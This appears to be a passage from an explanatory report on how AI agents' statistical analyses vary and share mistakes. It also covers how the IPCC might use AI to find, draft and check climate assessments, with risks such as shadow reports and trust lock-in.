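The low cost also helps critics. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to have their agents produce 4,392 analyses of the immigration data, all of which passed review. Anyone can see where a published result falls among these analyses. The paper proposes a score for this, the *m-value*, which is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the published one in the same direction. If 20 out of 1,000 analyses are that extreme, the m-value is 0.04.

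Of the results that human teams reported on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn at random from the agents' analyses. The teams may have reported selectively, or people and AI agents may prefer different methods. A low m-value shows only that a result is unusual, so an analyst who avoids a mistake that most others make will also have one.

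Publishing the whole range of results can also mislead if someone adds poor analyses to it. Suppose 80 out of 100 good analyses find that a chemical causes harm. A manufacturer adds 300 poorly designed ones, of which 30 find harm. Only 110 of the 400 analyses now find harm, so the company can say that nearly three-quarters found none. Gao and Xiao's agents guard against this by judging each option before seeing any results, but their judgements can be disputed. For Paper H, no version stayed significant under the test their agents chose, while 38% did under a test that a second AI model preferred.

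A fixed list of choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses fell outside the categories in that study's list. ForkSCOPE instead builds its list from the agents' code and flags choices an agent made in the code but never mentioned in its report. People still have to decide which of those choices are acceptable.

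### Do different models make the same mistakes?

One way to check an AI's analysis is to ask another developer's model to repeat it. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers that several hundred language models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

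Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, only about 0.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If instead they both get the same five questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer to three of them, 3.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Their agreement is still useful, but an answer they agree on is about eight times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their mistakes were independent.

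Those questions had known answers. There is less evidence about mistakes in data analysis, where it is often unclear what counts as a mistake. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second developer repeat all ten of their checks without seeing the first results. It reached the same overall verdict on six papers. The two models agreed on whether an option was valid in 66% of the cases they could compare.

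Three of the four different verdicts came from disagreements over the test of significance. The fourth, on Paper I, arose because the second model never proposed adjusting for a trend that had begun before the event under study, so it found that 46% of versions supported the paper's conclusion instead of 10%. Every omission Gao and Xiao observed made a paper look stronger than it was. They recommend asking several models to propose choices and combining the lists.

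Models from the same developer also share habits, and the resulting agreement can look like certainty. When Gao and Xiao gave the trading data to 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The spread of the OpenAI agents' answers was less than a sixth as wide as that of the Claude agents' answers. Someone who had used only the OpenAI agents might have thought the question was nearly settled. None of the Claude agents used a method that 58% of the human teams chose, though the wording of the task may have discouraged it.

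AI reviewers add less protection than you would expect from their pass rates. In Miao and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 28 out of 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed reports at random, at the same high rates as the AI and the human majority, would also agree about 70% of the time. The human reviewers didn't agree with one another much either.

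Simple programs and tests with known answers catch some mistakes better than an AI auditor does. In just under 1% of Bertran and colleagues' runs, the agent got the direction wrong, for instance by calling a hypothesis supported when the effect it had found pointed the other way. The AI auditor didn't catch these errors reliably, but a short program that compared the sign of the result with the hypothesis did. Scrambled data, like Miao and colleagues' immigration figures, provide a test with a known answer. If an agent keeps finding an effect in them, the agent is producing it, and researchers can see this without using a second model.

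### How far this applies to climate research

None of these AI studies used climate data. Their results probably apply most directly to research on how warming and climate policies affect people, which uses similar statistical methods on similarly messy records.

A study that didn't use AI agents suggests how widely results from the same data can vary. In 2021 Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton ran 800 plausible versions of an analysis of how temperature affects economic output. Many predicted data they hadn't been fitted to about equally well, but their projections differed widely. Among the best-performing versions in which heat affects economic growth, the 95% range for 2100 ran from an 84% loss of output to a 359% gain. Versions in which heat affects only the level of output projected losses of around 1–3%. An AI agent that ran one version and reported a single figure would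 hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

The problem also occurs in the natural sciences. In 2025 Elliot Gould and colleagues found that results varied widely when many ecologists analysed the same data. But climate physics gives analysts less freedom than ecology or economics does. Because energy is conserved, researchers can reject an analysis that doesn't account for all the heat entering the ocean. They can also compare thermometer readings with data from satellites and ocean buoys, whereas the teams in the football study had only one dataset. So a wide spread of results in studies of economic damage is no reason to doubt that people are warming the planet.

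Climate scientists have also long reported ranges of results. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* notes that climatologists and hydrologists traditionally publish results from many models side by side, and that their model comparisons resemble the football study. The comparison of eight AI models in a warmer ocean is a recent example. These ranges can be too narrow if the models share code or assumptions, just as the OpenAI agents had a common preference for counting shares.

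Even in physical climate science, an answer can depend on how someone defines the question. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the 2010 Russian heatwave was mainly natural, while Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% chance that Moscow's record July heat would not have happened without global warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both could be right. Natural variation explained most of the heatwave's intensity, but warming had made a heatwave that intense much more likely. A hundred AI agents asked whether climate change caused the heatwave might split the same way, and running more of them wouldn't settle it until someone specified whether the question was about intensity or likelihood.

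## How public bodies could use AI-generated assessments

When a hundred analysts or AI agents reach different conclusions, governments still need one account of the evidence to negotiate from. On climate change they get it from the IPCC, which takes years to write each report. AI could speed up that work, but the reports have authority partly because of the people and governments that take part.

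### How the IPCC writes a report

An IPCC report takes three to four years, according to *Background material* (2026), an IPCC workshop briefing that the IPCC has not formally endorsed. Scientists draft an outline, and governments agree on it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, usually five or six for each place. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. In the last cycle, the working group on mitigation received about 22,000 comments on its first draft and another 32,000 on its second.

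Finally, governments meet to approve the report's summary line by line, but they accept or reject the full report as a whole. The last cycle, from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, and the full assessment is about 8,000 pages long (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026, *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*).

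### What agreement adds to accuracy

Governments can easily dispute a scientific finding that would cost them money, unless their own delegates have approved the sentence stating it, which makes disputing it awkward. Buck and colleagues say that countries rarely question the approved summaries in UN climate talks. They think AI might be excellent at producing an authoritative summary of the science but undermine the political acceptance that makes the summary useful.

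Suppose one government's AI system gives 50 centimetres as the sea-level rise to plan for, and another's gives 70. Their delegates have to settle on a figure before they can discuss who pays for sea walls. If both governments had already accepted 55, the delegates could start by negotiating who pays, even if 60 later turned out to be right. Governments would still be tempted to free-ride, but they would have one less excuse for delay.

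The need for agreement can cause delay. In October 2026, governments in the IPCC failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish its next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some want all three in time for the 2028 global stocktake, a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and mitigation published after the stocktake. In early December, countries agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

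Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four proposed schedules for the IPCC's reports, which would finish between September 2028 and July 2029. One objection to the early dates is that authors, chosen only in August 2025, would have too little time. AI might help by reducing their workload, but it wouldn't help with the other objection, that timing the reports to fit the global stocktake politicises the science.

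### Three jobs for AI and four possible futures

AI could help the IPCC find and assess relevant papers, draft text, or explain the finished report to readers. Buck and colleagues describe four scenarios for the years to 2030, as thought experiments rather than predictions. The scenarios differ in how much work AI does by itself and how far people trust it.

| Scenario | AI's role | Trust in AI | Main problem for the IPCC |
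|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread agents | Does most of the work | High | Reports that take years seem obsolete |
| AI seen as more reliable than people | Assists people | High | Critics use trusted AI tools to challenge the IPCC |
| Caution among researchers | Assists people | Low | Authors struggle to keep up without tools that would help |
| Public backlash | Does most of the work | Low | Any use of AI becomes a reason to dismiss the report |

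Several of these could happen at once, for instance if scientists come to trust AI and voters don't. Buck and colleagues therefore want an approach that would work in all four. They expect the IPCC to settle somewhere between banning AI and requiring it.

Readers already put IPCC reports through chatbots, so the IPCC can't stop AI from interpreting its findings. It could offer an official chatbot that links each answer to a passage in the report, but the answer might still misstate the passage. Two policymakers who asked about thawing permafrost could also get slightly different answers. Developers can make a model's answers more consistent, but the model will then repeat its mistakes too. The safest official tool would probably find the relevant paragraphs and show them word for word, including terms such as "likely" that a paraphrase might drop.

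### What the IPCC allows now

By early December 2026, the IPCC didn't appear to have adopted an AI policy for all its work. Member governments would have to agree on one by consensus. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), they approved the Reading workshop, which covered AI, in February 2025. It took place a year later.

The scientists leading a special report on climate change and cities, the first report of the current cycle, have given its authors their own guidance on AI. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching for papers, translating text and organising data, if they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter's authors must declare how they used AI, and support staff are to check everything they submit. For its latest *Global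 Environment Outlook*, UNEP banned AI-generated text and required experts to get approval before any use of generative AI. It said each publication would disclose such use.

The IPCC's background paper supports caution with a list of things AI "cannot do", such as judging a study's rigour or assigning confidence ratings, and says incremental improvements won't remove these limits. This seems too strong, since Gao and Xiao's agents found real weaknesses in the statistics of published papers. A better reason to leave the final judgement to people is that someone has to take responsibility for it and defend it to governments.

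### The case for faster assessment

The background paper estimates that the climate literature doubles every five to six years, so it more than doubles during a seven-year assessment cycle. Chowdhary's *AI for IPCC* reports that authors assessed about 30,000 publications for the IPCC's fifth assessment and more than 66,000 for its sixth. That is only about 94 publications for each of the sixth assessment's 700 authors, but they had to find them among many others. One AI-assisted search for studies on removing carbon dioxide from the air found nearly 29,000, three to four times as many as earlier counts.

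Chowdhary, a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, proposes a "living" IPCC report that AI would keep up to date. The system would start with well-known papers on each topic, then follow citations and search for similar work. A language model would discard irrelevant papers and extract findings from the rest, linking each finding to its place in the source. A second model, with a different design and training data, would check the findings. People would check the additions, including any the models were unsure about.

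This is a plan and has no results yet. Chowdhary wants the search to find at least 90% of the papers that past IPCC reports cited, so it could meet the target and still miss 6,600 out of 66,000. The test may also be too easy, because the language model was probably trained on the old reports and may have memorized their citations. A stricter test would use the reference list of a report that the IPCC hasn't published yet.

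*The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) also describes how machine learning could assist each stage of an assessment. AI could make the process fairer as well as faster. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more to write them. Translation tools would help these researchers take part, so banning AI could also reduce the IPCC's legitimacy somewhat.

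### Why deliberation is hard to automate

According to Buck and colleagues, much of the IPCC's value comes from the discussions in which hundreds of researchers reach a shared understanding. IPCC authors draw on that understanding during the approval meeting, when they have to tell delegates whether a proposed wording still fits the evidence. Someone who had read only an AI's summary of the papers would find it difficult to make that judgement.

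If AI added findings to a report every day, governments couldn't approve each one, and the online text would soon differ from the text they had accepted. The IPCC could avoid this by having AI update a separate database of evidence, marked as unapproved. Every few years, people would use the database to write a summary for governments to approve. This would speed up the search for evidence without implying that governments had agreed to the latest additions.

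If agents did most of the drafting, authors would mainly check the drafts. Checking the claims might be manageable. If each of 8,000 pages made ten claims, and it took 15 minutes to compare each claim with its source, 700 authors would need about 29 hours each. Noticing what the agents had left out would be much harder, because checking the claims in a draft doesn't reveal which papers are missing.

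IPCC authors might also approve text without checking it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested an AI system for literature reviews that can't proceed until a person approves its work. After using it briefly, 22 of 63 people said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey didn't measure how many errors they would miss, and IPCC authors might be more careful with a report that carries their names. The IPCC could test this by planting a few known errors in trial drafts and counting how many its authors catch.

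### Shadow reports

Rival groups could use AI to write their own assessments from the same literature. Buck and colleagues call these "shadow versions". The US Energy Department's report shows that a government can produce a rival assessment without AI, but AI would make it much cheaper to write one for every country or political party. A group could also submit its version while the IPCC's draft was under review, then claim that the IPCC's authors had ignored a better analysis.

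A shadow report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose 100 sound studies have examined how warming affects a crop, and 80 found losses while 20 found none. A report that cites all 20 but only ten of the 80 can truthfully state that two-thirds of its studies found no loss. Readers could detect this if each report listed every study considered for it, with reasons for leaving any out.

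Some shadow reports would be useful. If one listed 50 relevant papers that the IPCC had missed, the IPCC's authors should read them. Buck and colleagues raise the idea of each chapter team producing an official AI version of its chapter and explaining where the team's judgement differs, but warn that this could be demanding and demoralising. The teams could limit the work by covering only the most disputed findings.

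### Trust lock-in

A mediocre AI assessment tool that becomes popular early could stay popular, because people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted. Forethought calls this risk *trust lock-in*. A tool that someone built to push an agenda but presented as neutral could stay popular in the same way.

Public bodies that share figures have a further reason to stay with a familiar tool. Suppose ten ministries use the same tool, and a better one would bring each of them 5 units of benefit a year. A ministry that switched alone would lose 8 units a year because its figures would no longer match the others', leaving it 3 worse off overall. All ten might therefore stay, although each would gain 5 if they switched together. This problem is easier to solve than free-riding on emissions, because once the ministries agree to switch, none gains by breaking the agreement.

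Some tool will be first, as Forethought points out, so avoiding early tools wouldn't prevent lock-in. A public body can instead make it easier to switch tools by keeping its data and prompts in open formats, signing short contracts and testing rival tools before renewing. These steps would also help if a company withdrew a model halfway through an assessment, a risk that the IPCC's background paper raises. The IPCC would also need to archive the evidence behind each finding, so that people could check a 2026 result in 2029 without the original model.

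### What makes an AI source trustworthy

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trustworthy AI source needs three qualities. The researchers work at Google, which sells AI systems, but their standards would be hard for any developer to meet.

An AI system that produces assessments for public bodies should have shown in tests that it is competent in the relevant subject. This includes explaining why experts disagree and recognising when a question is settled despite loud dissent. Its claims should be *falsifiable*, meaning that other people could show them to be wrong if they are. The system should record its evidence, its tools, how it chose its sources and what would change its conclusion. It should also behave honestly, for example by admitting what it doesn't know and looking for evidence against its own view.

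Falsifiability seems the most useful of these to a public body, because outsiders can act on it. If the Potsdam researchers' estimate of lost income had come with a note that it fell by more than half when Uzbekistan was excluded, readers would have known where to look for the fault. But a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make users too confident. An auditor should therefore rerun the analysis as well as read the explanation.

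### Which safeguards have people tried?

People have tried parts of several safeguards, but mostly in research studies instead of official assessments.

| Safeguard | What people have tried | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open records of sources and prompts | The IPCC's cities report requires authors to declare their use of AI | Analyses that someone ran and discarded |
| Outside audits | UNESCO's researchers tested up to 33 models on climate questions | Changes to a model after the test |
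| Several competing systems | Gao and Xiao had a second developer's model repeat ten checks | Mistakes that the systems share |
| Required human approval | Islam and colleagues surveyed 63 users of such a system | Approval without reading |

Automatic records would be more reliable than declarations, because authors may forget what they used or leave it out. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents log each exchange, including who asked for what and which sources the answer used, in a form nobody can alter. They note that tracking identities could expose people to surveillance. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", where libraries and universities would maintain collections of reliable material that people have vetted. Approved IPCC reports would be an obvious inclusion. The paper doesn't report a trial of either proposal.

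Finding builders whose incentives suit the public is harder. Forethought would like them to be well funded and free of pressure to maximise profit, engagement or political influence, but doubts that many organisations are excellent in both respects. As a compromise, it proposes that smaller public-interest groups test large companies' tools and publish the results. UNESCO's study did something similar without the cost of building a model. A government could fund such tests every year and renew a company's contract only if its current model passed.
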